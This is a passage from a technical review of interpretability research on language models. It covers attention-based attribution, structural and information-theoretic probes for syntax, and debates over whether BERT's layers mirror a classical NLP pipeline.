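With the largest bonus, 2, the average attention on these tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama-3.2-1B. The reported increase of 16–24% is relative to the tokens' original attention, so the share of all attention that moved was smaller. The increase was modest given that a bonus of 2 multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

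The models did not reliably do better. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B gained an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but lost a little at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. Llama-3.2-3B did worse by up to 5 points, but only two runs support that result. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing and does not drive it.

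That goes further than their evidence. They confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so it may not have occurred at longer distances. The bonus also applied to all heads, so it could have disrupted heads that were already useful. *Token Alignment Heads* removed a few selected heads and made translation sharply worse, so attention in particular heads can matter a great deal even if raising average attention does nothing.

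In a second experiment, the models had to recall a name from one of four similar facts. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above all three wrong ones 84.0% of the time, compared with 58.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. Average attention had fallen less with distance in OPT-1.3B (by 82%) than in the Llama model (by 90%), so the model that kept more attention on distant words also recalled better. Dangal and Shakya nonetheless present the recall results as evidence against a link between attention and recall.

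### Attention as raw material for a prediction

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared last-layer attention with other attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They blanked out input words at random, with probabilities based on each method's scores, and adjusted the scores so every method removed the same expected amount. Without this adjustment, a method can look better just because it keeps more words.

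Removing the words that attention scored highest changed the output about as much as removing words by random scores, with averages of 0.768 against 0.779 in one model and 0.507 against 0.499 in the other. The first model's averages are misleading because every method had much larger values on one dataset, so that dataset dominated. Attention did worse than random scores there, but better on three of the other four datasets. When the high-scoring words were kept instead, attention clearly beat random scores in both models (0.493 against 0.427, and 0.461 against 0.365) and came close to the best gradient methods (0.505 and 0.467). Raw attention did poorly on these tests, but its rivals did not do much better.

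A more promising approach is to learn which heads to rely on. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) removes parts of the input in a set of training examples, measures the effect on the output, and fits a model that predicts the effect from attention weights. On new examples, the fitted model was competitive with a method that repeats the removals for each example and needs much more computation. The fitted model can't account for interactions between tokens, such as those in two passages that state the same fact.

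*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, it describes each image region by 1,152 average attention weights, one per head, and predicts what would happen if the model could not attend to that region. The predictions are fast enough to appear as the model writes. However, the method was trained only on cases the model answered correctly, so it may be less reliable for wrong answers, which an auditor would most want to explain.

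## Finding syntax with probes

Attention weights describe how a model mixes its hidden states, but researchers can read the states themselves with probes. They have used probes to recover most of the links in sentences' parse trees from models not trained to parse. Researchers needed several more years of tests to find out how much of this success came from the models rather than from the probes, word meanings or word order. The recovered trees are much better than simple baselines but least reliable for long and deeply nested sentences.

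### Training a probe

To train a probe, a researcher needs sentences that people have annotated. For English grammar, a common source is the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with parses. The researcher runs the language model on each sentence and saves each word's hidden state at one layer, usually averaging the vectors when the model splits a word into pieces. The probe then learns to predict the annotations from the saved vectors. The language model is frozen, so training changes only the probe's parameters.

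A simple probe for parts of speech is

ŷ = softmax(A h + b)

Here h is the hidden state of one word, A is a matrix with a row for each of the treebank's 45 tags, and b holds one number per tag. The probe receives only one word's vector, so it can tag "love" as a noun in "love is blind" and as a verb in "they love cats" only if that vector contains information about the neighbouring words.

Finally, the researcher scores the probe on sentences left out of its training data. The researcher usually chooses the layer and other settings on one held-out section of the treebank and runs the final test on another. A good score means that a single rule for reading the hidden states also works on new sentences.

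### Distances that form a tree

A parse connects all the words in a sentence, unlike a tag, which belongs to a single word. In a dependency tree, every word except the root has a link to the word it depends on. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on "chase". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "dogs" is at distance 1 from "chase" and 2 from "cats".

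Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in hidden states. Their structural probe is a single matrix B, which projects each hidden state to a new point. The probe then measures the squared distance between points:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

The projection is necessary because a hidden state contains much besides grammar, and B can ignore the rest. Training looks for the B that minimizes

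Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |

where d_T is the tree distance between words i and j of sentence s, and |s| is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by |s|² stops long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating.

Suppose B sends "dogs" to (1, 0), "chase" to (0, 0) and "cats" to (0, 1).

| Pair | Difference | Squared distance | Tree distance |
|---|---|---|---|
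| dogs, chase | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| chase, cats | (0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| dogs, cats | (1, −1) | 2 | 2 |

The probe's distances match those in the parse tree exactly. To get a tree from the distances, Hewitt and Manning take the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Linking "dogs" to "chase" and "chase" to "cats" gives a total of 2. Any other tree has to include the link between "dogs" and "cats", which brings the total to 3.

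Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones, but did not settle why. The example suggests part of the reason. The plain distance between the nouns could be 2 only if they lay on exactly opposite sides of the verb. A third word that depended on "chase", such as "often", could not then be at distance 2 from both nouns. With squared distances, the third word can take a new direction, such as (0, 0, 1).

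Distances don't show which word of a linked pair depends on the other. To find this direction, Hewitt and Manning trained another matrix so that the squared length of a word's projected vector matched its depth, the number of links between it and the root. The deeper word of a pair is the dependent. Neither matrix gives the type of a link, such as subject or object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) recovers both type and direction by training a probe on angles as well as distances, so that the differences between the projected vectors of linked words point the same way for links of the same type and at right angles for links of different types.

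### What the structural probe recovered

The standard score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of links in the human-made tree that also appear in the probe's tree, ignoring direction and type. If the probe had linked "dogs" to both "chase" and "cats", it would have matched one of the two correct links, for a UUAS of 50%.

Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and ELMo, an earlier language model with two recurrent layers on top of ordinary word vectors.

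| Source of the tree | UUAS | Root correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Averages of word vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| ELMo's word vectors with an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

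The top scores can only be interpreted against the baselines. About half of the links in English join neighbouring words, so linking each word to the next gets 48.9%. A recurrent layer with random weights gets 59.8%, mostly through small changes to that chain of neighbours. BERT-large scores about 23 points higher than this, and only that difference is clearly due to what the model learned. It is still a big improvement for a model that was not trained on parse trees.

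The information was also compact. Hidden states in these models have 768 or 1,024 dimensions, but projecting them to more than 64 or 128 did not improve the results further.

Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a larger network would almost certainly recover more links from the same hidden states. They chose a single matrix because it tests a much stricter claim, that one simple measure of distance works for every pair of words in every sentence. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an informal account of the work, adds that a probe can show only whether a model encodes syntax in a form the probe can extract, not whether the model has learned syntax. It also includes recovered trees that attach "the" to a verb, a mistake no ordinary parser would make.

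### Probes that memorize

The treebank's training set has nearly a million tagged words, so a probe could learn a lot of grammar from the annotations alone. For example, it could memorize that "dogs" is a noun. It would then score well on any vectors that let it identify the word, even if the model had not represented parts of speech.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much probes can memorize by training them on arbitrary labels. They gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same everywhere, so "dogs" might always be a preposition and "chase" always a number. For dependency links, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always link to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe can learn these control tasks only by memorizing words. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the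 real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo. The bilinear probe uses one matrix to score pairs of words.

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags | Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tags | Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
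| Links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Links | Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On tags, the large multilayer probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points but was far better at memorizing. On links, it learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than real grammar, so its 92.3% accuracy on real grammar is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the probe to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity on tags with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably help. Even the simple linear probe memorized enough to get 71.2% on arbitrary tags.

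Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent grammar best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may exist because words are easier to identify there.

Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorized the real task. This objection applies less to the structural probe than to most probes. When Hewitt and Manning trained it on word vectors without context, which identify each word very well, it did much worse than simply linking each word to its neighbour, so it evidently cannot learn to parse from the words alone.

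### Counting the cost of the probe

With control tasks, researchers still have to search for a probe of the right size. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) instead include the probe's complexity in the score. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

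If a probe gives the correct tag probability p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.07 bits when p is 0.95. Without a probe, sending one of 45 equally likely tags takes about 5.5 bits. The receiver also needs the probe, so the description length is the total number of bits needed to send the tags and the probe.

Voita and Titov calculate it in two ways. In the variational version, Alice sends the probe's weights, each with only as much precision as it needs:

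L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [ Σ_i log₂ p_θ(y_i | h_i) ]

Alice and Bob agree in advance on a starting distribution α over the weights θ, and β is the distribution after training. The KL term is the code length of the probe, and the rest is the average code length of the tags y_i.

In the online version, Alice sends the tags in blocks and never sends the probe's weights. She sends the first 0.1% of the tags without a probe, and she and the receiver each train the same probe on them. She uses this probe to send the next 0.1%, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue with larger and larger blocks. If the hidden states organize the tags clearly, the probe learns from few examples and most of the tags take few bits to send.

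These are the results for ELMo with a large multilayer probe. Each cell gives real tags first, then arbitrary ones.

| Layer | Accuracy | Variational length (kilobits) | Online length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On the plain word vectors, accuracy was higher for arbitrary tags than for real ones, but the arbitrary tags took far more bits to encode. On layer 1, the accuracies differed by less than six points, while the description lengths differed by a factor of more than five. The variational version also removes units the probe doesn't need. For layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for real tags, and 272 and 260 for arbitrary ones.

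Description length was also more consistent across probe designs. Voita and Titov tried ten designs on the word vectors. Accuracy was higher on the wrong task for eight of them, while description length gave the right result for all ten. But description length still depends on the family of probes and how they learn, so it measures how easily a certain kind of probe can extract information, not just whether the information is there.

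### The sentence already contains its syntax

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole idea of restricting probes. If the question is how much information the hidden states R contain about a tag T, the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. The average number of bits needed to send a tag using a probe can't be lower than H(T | R), so the best probe gives the closest estimate of it. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, and there is no difference between reading structure from the hidden states and learning the task. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalize memorization, which is a normal part of knowing a language.

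They then prove that the answer is known before anyone trains a probe. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about its syntax than the sentence does. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vectors, so in principle one could work back from the hidden states to the sentence, and they cannot contain less. If S is the sentence, then

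I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S))

We would therefore learn about English rather than BERT from a perfect probe. The same reasoning applies to a network with random weights, as long as it also gives different sentences different vectors.

To see how much context adds in practice, Pimentel and colleagues compared, in eleven languages, a multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. BERT gave more information about parts of speech in only five of the languages. For dependency types, which describe how two linked words are related, the largest gain was in English, where fastText reduced the initial uncertainty from 4.48 bits to 1.00 and BERT reduced it to 0.45.

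Pimentel and colleagues describe this as at most 12% more information, which is the 0.55-bit difference as a share of the original 4.48 bits. But BERT also removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText had left, which seems a fairer measure of what context contributed. In some languages BERT appeared to give less information than fastText. Their theory rules this out, and they attribute the result to the difficulty of learning from limited data.

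Those impossible results support the main reply to the theorem, that what matters is how easily a probe can extract the information. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but it is useless to a reader without the key. Each layer of a transformer is similarly limited, because it can only apply its own fixed operations to the vectors it receives. If a single matrix can extract a parse tree, a later attention head could too, because heads begin by multiplying hidden states by matrices, though this doesn't show that any head does.

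Pimentel and colleagues accept this interpretation and urge researchers to define ease of extraction more carefully. Description length is roughly an attempt to do so. Their theorem makes the claim that BERT "contains" syntax uninteresting, but it doesn't undermine Hewitt and Manning's narrower claim that trained models arrange syntax in a simple form, much more so than untrained ones.

### Sentences made of nonsense words

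A probe might also guess the links in "dogs chase cats" from what the words mean, since dogs are known for chasing cats. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tried to remove such clues. They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in test sentences from the English Web Treebank with invented words of the same grammatical form, so "dogs chase cats" might become "plurgs thrane flebs". The correct trees stayed the same. They trained the probes on normal sentences and tested them on both versions.

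The experiments used the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with two probes, the structural probe and the perceptron probe. Both probes learn a distance between words, but the perceptron probe's training directly rewards getting the spanning tree right.

With the perceptron probe, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences. All three models still beat the baselines, and BERT scored 20.4 points higher than word vectors with position information. For the structural probe, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell instead measured the correlation between predicted and true distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that uses only sentence length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's correlation fell slightly below the one obtained by linking each word to the next (0.580 against 0.584).

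The probes clearly relied on something that nonsense words lack, though it's less clear that this was meaning. The models had probably never seen the invented words, so they may have had trouble working out even the words' parts of speech. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say that the probes may be at fault, because they were trained only on normal text. They say a fair test of the models would train probes on nonsense sentences too, but they didn't have enough invented words to do that.

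They also point out that an undirected tree without labels leaves out a lot. Five words can form only 125 such trees, and some are much more common than others, so a probe can improve its score by guessing typical shapes. Adding directions and the 36 link types in their treebank raises the number of possible trees to more than a billion.

### Long links and deep clauses

Most of these studies average their results over ordinary text, where most links are short and easy. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) asked which links the probes miss. They tested the structural and polar probes on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large, using the English Web Treebank and 80,000 sentences built to vary one property at a time.

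The probes had a strong bias towards nearby words. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", having three words between the subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell with depth in the tree. For the deepest links in natural text, the trained probe was no more accurate than distances between the raw hidden states.

Some failures occurred in ordinary sentences. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the verb belongs with "keys", but the probe tended to link it to "cabinet" as well. The error was more common when both nouns were singular or both plural, so that either could agree with the verb. The problem was somewhat smaller with BERT-large, which uses context from both directions. In the informal Stanford account, BERT-large had kept subjects and verbs close despite several nouns in between, but the account showed this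 in only four example sentences.

The distance between a subject and its verb could affect the probe's accuracy more than how deeply the pair was nested. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the probe was better at linking "fox" to "protects", which are adjacent but the most deeply nested pair, than "mouse" to "moves". People also find such sentences hard, but the probes had trouble with "The keys to the cabinet are big" too, which people don't find hard, so the probes' errors only partly resemble human ones.

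A word's predictability made little difference to accuracy. Diego-Simón and colleagues take this as a hint that probes should work better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deep links. This doesn't conflict with the nonsense-word test, because a surprising word such as "furiously" still appears in the model's training data.

Despite these weaknesses, the probes recovered links far more accurately than the raw hidden states or a baseline based on word order. The errors may come from the probes' training data, in which most links are between neighbours. The models may also store syntax in a form that no single matrix can extract, or they may represent difficult sentences badly. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

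In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) broke UUAS down by type of link in five models, from BERT-base to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. Probes did best on fixed combinations, such as a passive verb and its auxiliary, and better on objects than on subjects. They did worst on clauses that modify a verb, such as the "because" clause in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". The frequency of each link type did not explain these differences.

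The distance between the linked words and the diversity of the words at the head of the link predicted most of the variation. Link types whose heads have very different vectors are harder to recover. None of these patterns appeared in a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with scrambled word order, so they do not come simply from which words tend to occur together.

The probe therefore gets some links right less often than an average UUAS of 80% suggests. An auditor who wants to know which event a "because" clause explains would be relying on one of the least reliable links.

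### Distinctions the training trees lack

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, found evidence that structural probes pick up more than the annotations taught them. They trained probes on 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, then measured distances in sets of questions such as these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
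- What did she think he ate?

In the annotation scheme used for training, the inner subject and verb ("him" and "eat", or "he" and "ate") are always one link apart. A probe that had only learned the scheme should give roughly the same distance each time. But in all 13 models and at most layers, the distance was longer with "expect" than in the "see" question, and shorter with "think". The changes were modest, about 5–20% of the original distance. Chen and Chin explain them with a theory in which grammar builds sentences in separate blocks, and words that share a finished block are more closely bound.

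Parts of the result have simpler explanations. The word "to" separates the pair in the "expect" question, and probes are sensitive to the distance between words. "He" can only be a subject, while "him" usually isn't one, which might bring "he" closer to its verb. To rule these out, Chen and Chin left the words unchanged and replaced the model's internal representation of the outer verb with that of another verb, such as replacing "expect" with "think". The theory predicts that this will move the inner subject closer to its verb but further from "what", or the reverse. The two distances changed in opposite directions in 8 of the 13 models. This is fairly good evidence that the outer verb affects how the model represents the inner clause, though the effect is less consistent than the original pattern.

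### Predicting hidden states from grammar

Even a perfect probe wouldn't show how much of a hidden state concerns grammar, because a small part of the vector could be enough for the probe. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the usual direction to find out. Their encoding probe takes a list of known features, such as a word's part of speech, and predicts the hidden state from them with a linear regression. They score it by the share of variation in the hidden states that it fails to predict:

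UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

SS_res is the sum of squared errors, and SS_tot is the sum of squared deviations from the average. To measure what a group of features contributes, they remove it, refit the regression and see how much UV rises. If UV is 0.40 with all the features and 0.45 without the grammatical ones, the grammatical features reduce UV by 0.05 beyond what the other features can.

Ordinary probes and encoding probes can give very different results. In wav2vec2, a speech model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at its best layer and the speech sound with 70.3%. But removing the speaker's identity from the encoding probe raised UV less than removing the sounds did. In a version trained to recognize speakers, ordinary probes could still identify sounds from the top layers, although sounds explained almost none of the variation there.

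For BERT, Shen and colleagues compared grammatical features with fastText vectors, which represent word identity. Removing either raised UV, and removing the word vectors raised it more. They conclude that BERT's hidden states encode syntax beyond what word identity explains, which partly addresses the worry about memorization.

The ranking of words above grammar is shaky, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, because a fastText vector has 100 numbers and carries far more detail than the grammatical features. When they compressed the vectors to 25 numbers in a test on wav2vec2, the words' contribution fell to about 57% of its original size.

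The evidence for syntax is also weaker than it looks. The grammatical features include the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length, as well as parts of speech, link types and depth in the tree. BERT receives every token's position as input, so some of the contribution credited to syntax may come from word order. Removing only the features for parts of speech, link types and depth would give a better estimate of how much is due to grammar.

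## Whether the layers follow the order of the old pipeline

Some layers of a model give better parse trees than others, so researchers have asked whether the layers work like the stages of a pipeline, with parts of speech first, then a parse, then meaning. In BERT, probes can on average solve simple grammatical tasks using earlier layers than they need for tasks about meaning. But the exact order depends on how researchers calculate it and which sentences they test, and the order doesn't show that the model uses the result of one step in the next.

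### Two measures of depth

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes on eight labelling tasks while keeping BERT's weights frozen. Each probe predicts a label from the hidden states of a word or phrase, or a pair of them, marked in advance.

To see which layers a task draws on, they let the probe mix all of them:

h_i = γ Σ_ℓ s_ℓ h_i^(ℓ)

Here h_i^(ℓ) is the hidden state of token i at layer ℓ, with layer 0 standing for the word vectors that enter the first layer. The mixing weights s_ℓ are positive and add up to 1, and γ scales the result. Each task has its own weights, which the probe learns during training. Their centre of gravity is the average layer number, weighted by s_ℓ:

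centre of gravity = Σ_ℓ ℓ · s_ℓ

A probe that gave the same weight to layers 0 to 24 would have a centre of gravity of 12.

The other measure looks at how much each layer adds. Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes for each task, where probe P^(ℓ) can use only layers 0 to ℓ, and calculated the gain from each new layer:

Δ^(ℓ) = Score(P^(ℓ)) − Score(P^(ℓ−1))

expected layer = Σ_ℓ ℓ · Δ^(ℓ) / Σ_ℓ Δ^(ℓ)

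Suppose adding layer 1 raises a probe's score by 6 points, adding layers 2 and 8 raises it by 2 points each, and the other layers add nothing. The expected layer is (6 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 8) / 10, or 2.6. This measure counts only gains, so it excludes whatever the probe could already do with the word vectors.

These are the results for the 24-layer version of BERT, with examples based on the sentences about the conference in Canada.

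| Task | Example of a decision | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | "fly" is a verb | 3.39 | 11.68 |
| Constituents | "the conference" is a noun phrase | 3.79 | 13.06 |
| Dependencies | "I" is the subject of "fly" | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Entities | "Canada" is a place | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| Semantic roles | "I" is the one who flies | 6.54 | 13.63 |
| Coreference | "It" is the conference | 9.47 | 15.80 |
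| Proto-roles | the person flying does so on purpose | 9.93 | 12.72 |
| Relations | in "damage from the fire", the fire is the cause | 9.40 | 12.83 |

Part-of-speech tags have the earliest expected layer, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference, much as in an engineered pipeline. Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT represents the steps of the traditional pipeline "in an interpretable and localizable way".

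### Gains that start early and continue

The centre of gravity supports this conclusion much less strongly. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) calculated the correlation between each measure and the pipeline order of the eight tasks. It was 0.933 for the expected layer but only 0.319 for the centre of gravity, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). For relations and proto-roles, the centre of gravity is within one layer of 12, the value that equal weights would give, so it provides little evidence about which layers matter most for those tasks.

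A task can also have a high expected layer without making its largest gain there. Niu and colleagues point out that the largest gain came at the first layer in six of the eight tasks, and within the first four layers in all of them. A coreference probe, for instance, might gain 4 points at layer 1 and 1 point at each of layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. Its expected layer would be 8.8, compared with 2.6 for the probe above. Both make their largest gain at layer 1, but the coreference probe's expected layer is higher because its gains continue for longer.

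The data fit this pattern. Niu and colleagues measured how far each task's gains were from an even spread over the layers, and found a correlation of −0.869 with pipeline order, meaning that later tasks tended to have more evenly spread gains. They argue that the last three tasks in the table cannot be localized at all. They also argue that the results are equally consistent with parallel "stripes" of surface, syntactic and semantic information that run through all the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

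This difference matters to someone who wants to read intermediate results. If BERT worked like a pipeline, some layer would hold a complete parse before any work on semantic roles had begun. With parallel bands, both would be partly available from the first layer onwards, and there would be no natural layer at which to inspect either.

Niu and colleagues also object to averaging layer numbers. Layer 8 comes after layer 4 but isn't necessarily twice as far through the computation, so they consider the numbers fit only for ranking. Instead, they ranked each task's gains by size and compared that ranking with the order of the layers. In all eight tasks the gains tended to shrink with depth, most clearly for parts of speech (a Kendall's τ of 0.66) and least for relations (0.26). The τ values still had a correlation of −0.793 with the pipeline order. So the order doesn't depend entirely on averaging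 layer numbers, although this test can't distinguish a later start from a slower finish either.

Negative gains cause a more practical problem. A probe with access to one more layer should do at least as well, since it could ignore the new layer, but Niu and colleagues found that scores often fell substantially. Tenney and colleagues suggest that new layers can introduce distracting features that cause the probe to overfit. If the probe in the first example lost 1 point at layer 20, its expected layer would drop from 2.6 to (26 − 20) / (10 − 1), or 0.67, which makes no sense as a location because it is before the first layer.

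Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah's study of the 12-layer BERT also placed surface information at the bottom, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Niu and colleagues reanalysed its ten tasks. Surface tasks, such as judging sentence length, peaked early, but the three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones all peaked at layers 6 to 9. The correlation between a task's best layer and its level (surface, syntactic or semantic) was 0.596 for all ten tasks and 0.269 without the surface tasks. Some of the peaks were also very slight. For recognizing a sentence's tense, layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

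### The distance between words

A task may also appear deep because its test examples involve words that are far apart. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) reproduced the main results of Tenney and colleagues and then divided the examples by context length, the number of tokens a decision spans. The entity label of "Canada" spans one token, while a link between a pronoun and its noun spans everything from one to the other.

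The expected layers for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations all rose when the examples included longer contexts. This could reverse the order of two tasks. When Slobodkin and colleagues compared examples of similar length, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every length range. But dependencies had the higher expected layer when they all spanned at least nine tokens and the entities all spanned three to five.

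For example, suppose dependencies have an expected layer of 3 for short contexts and 6 for long ones, while entities have 4 and 7. Dependencies come first at either length, but if the test set has long dependencies and short entities, their expected layers will be 6 and 4, and entities will appear to come first. Entities also come before dependencies in the table above, so at least that part of the order may reflect the test sentences more than the tasks.

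Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven tasks by changing the mixture of context lengths, though many of these would need unusual test sets. Context length therefore does not make the order arbitrary. When they gave pairs of tasks the same mixture of lengths, one difference in expected layer became more than 50 times larger and another shrank by 86%. A gap of a layer or two between tasks is therefore weak evidence of their order unless the researchers have controlled for length.

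### Newer and larger models

BERT is small and old by current standards, and unlike most current language models it reads text in both directions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) covers 25 models and six languages. The models range from BERT and GPT-2 to versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Li and Subramani trained probes to predict a word's lemma (its base form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense).

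Linear probes identified lemmas with 80–100% accuracy in the first layers, but their accuracy then fell steadily, from about 90% to 30% in one English model and from 95% to 25% in Turkish. They identified inflection with at least 90% accuracy at every layer in English, German, French and Russian. Small neural networks used as probes lost less accuracy on lemmas than linear probes did, which suggests that the deeper layers still contain much of the lemma information in a form that is harder to extract.

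The layers only partly resemble a pipeline. It is not surprising that lemmas can be recovered early, because the first layers are closest to the input and a word usually determines its own lemma. Inflection isn't tied to any particular layers. Lemmas also become harder to recover in later layers, whereas a pipeline stores them for the rest of the process.

*Echoes of BERT*, an October 2025 revision by Li and Subramani, made a much broader claim. Its abstract covers eight tasks and reports that modern models also follow the classical order, with syntax in early layers, entities and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference and relations later. However, the abstract of the version published in July 2026 covers only lexical identity and inflection. The detailed evidence about word forms is good, but the case for a full pipeline in these models is less secure.

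Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tested a wider range of word properties in ten models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used 58 features, mostly based on people's ratings or reaction times, such as how pleasant a word is, how concrete it is, and how quickly people recognize it. For each feature, they trained linear probes on hidden states that they had extracted in three ways:

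- from the word on its own
- from the word in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?"
- from the word in 50 ordinary sentences, averaging the results

The extraction method changed how deep in the network a property appeared to be. With isolated words, the best layers tended to be later and the peaks sharper. With words in context, the probes did better on every feature, and their selectivity stayed at 80–90% of its maximum through large parts of the network. The differences between extraction methods were about as large as those between models. Someone who used only isolated words might conclude that a property belongs to a few late layers, even though a probe could read it almost as well from many other layers when the words were in context.

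Even so, the models shared an order. Word frequency was easiest to read at earlier layers, while pleasantness, concreteness and other properties connected with experience were easiest to read at later ones. When representations were averaged over contexts, the correlation between any two models' orderings of the features was above 0.3, and it exceeded 0.7 for some pairs with the same general design. The last layer was never the best one, probably because it is used to predict a word rather than to represent a word's properties.

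Tikhomirova and Wulff summarize each feature's depth with a centre of mass, which has the same weakness as the other averages. Before averaging, they subtract the feature's lowest selectivity at any layer from its selectivity at every layer. A feature with selectivity of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.50 at three successive layers therefore gets the same centre as one with 0, 0.52 and 0, though only the second is located in the middle. Their features also describe single words, so they are evidence of a progression from a word's usage to its meaning, but not of a parser that runs before a semantic role labeller.

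The progression towards meaning may also be incomplete. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that the structure of representations often reflects shared words rather than shared meaning.

### Whether later layers build on earlier ones

A probe might find syntax at layer 4 and semantic roles at layer 7 even if the model computed the roles without using the syntax, so a clear order would not show that the layers form a pipeline.

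Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested the dependence between layers directly, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B. They ran the model normally on ten maths word problems, then ran it again while skipping one layer, and measured how this changed what each later layer contributed:

change in layer l = ‖c_l − c′_l‖ / ‖c_l‖

Here c_l is the vector that layer l normally adds to the hidden state, and c′_l is what it adds when an earlier layer is missing. A value of 0 means that layer l did exactly the same thing without the earlier layer.

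Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed what later layers contributed. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, although it still affected the prediction of the next word. When they skipped layers only for earlier tokens, most of the second half barely mattered for later tokens. They also converted the hidden state at each layer directly into a prediction, and from about the middle of the model these predictions moved steadily closer to the final one. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the next-word probabilities and does not produce results for other layers to build on.

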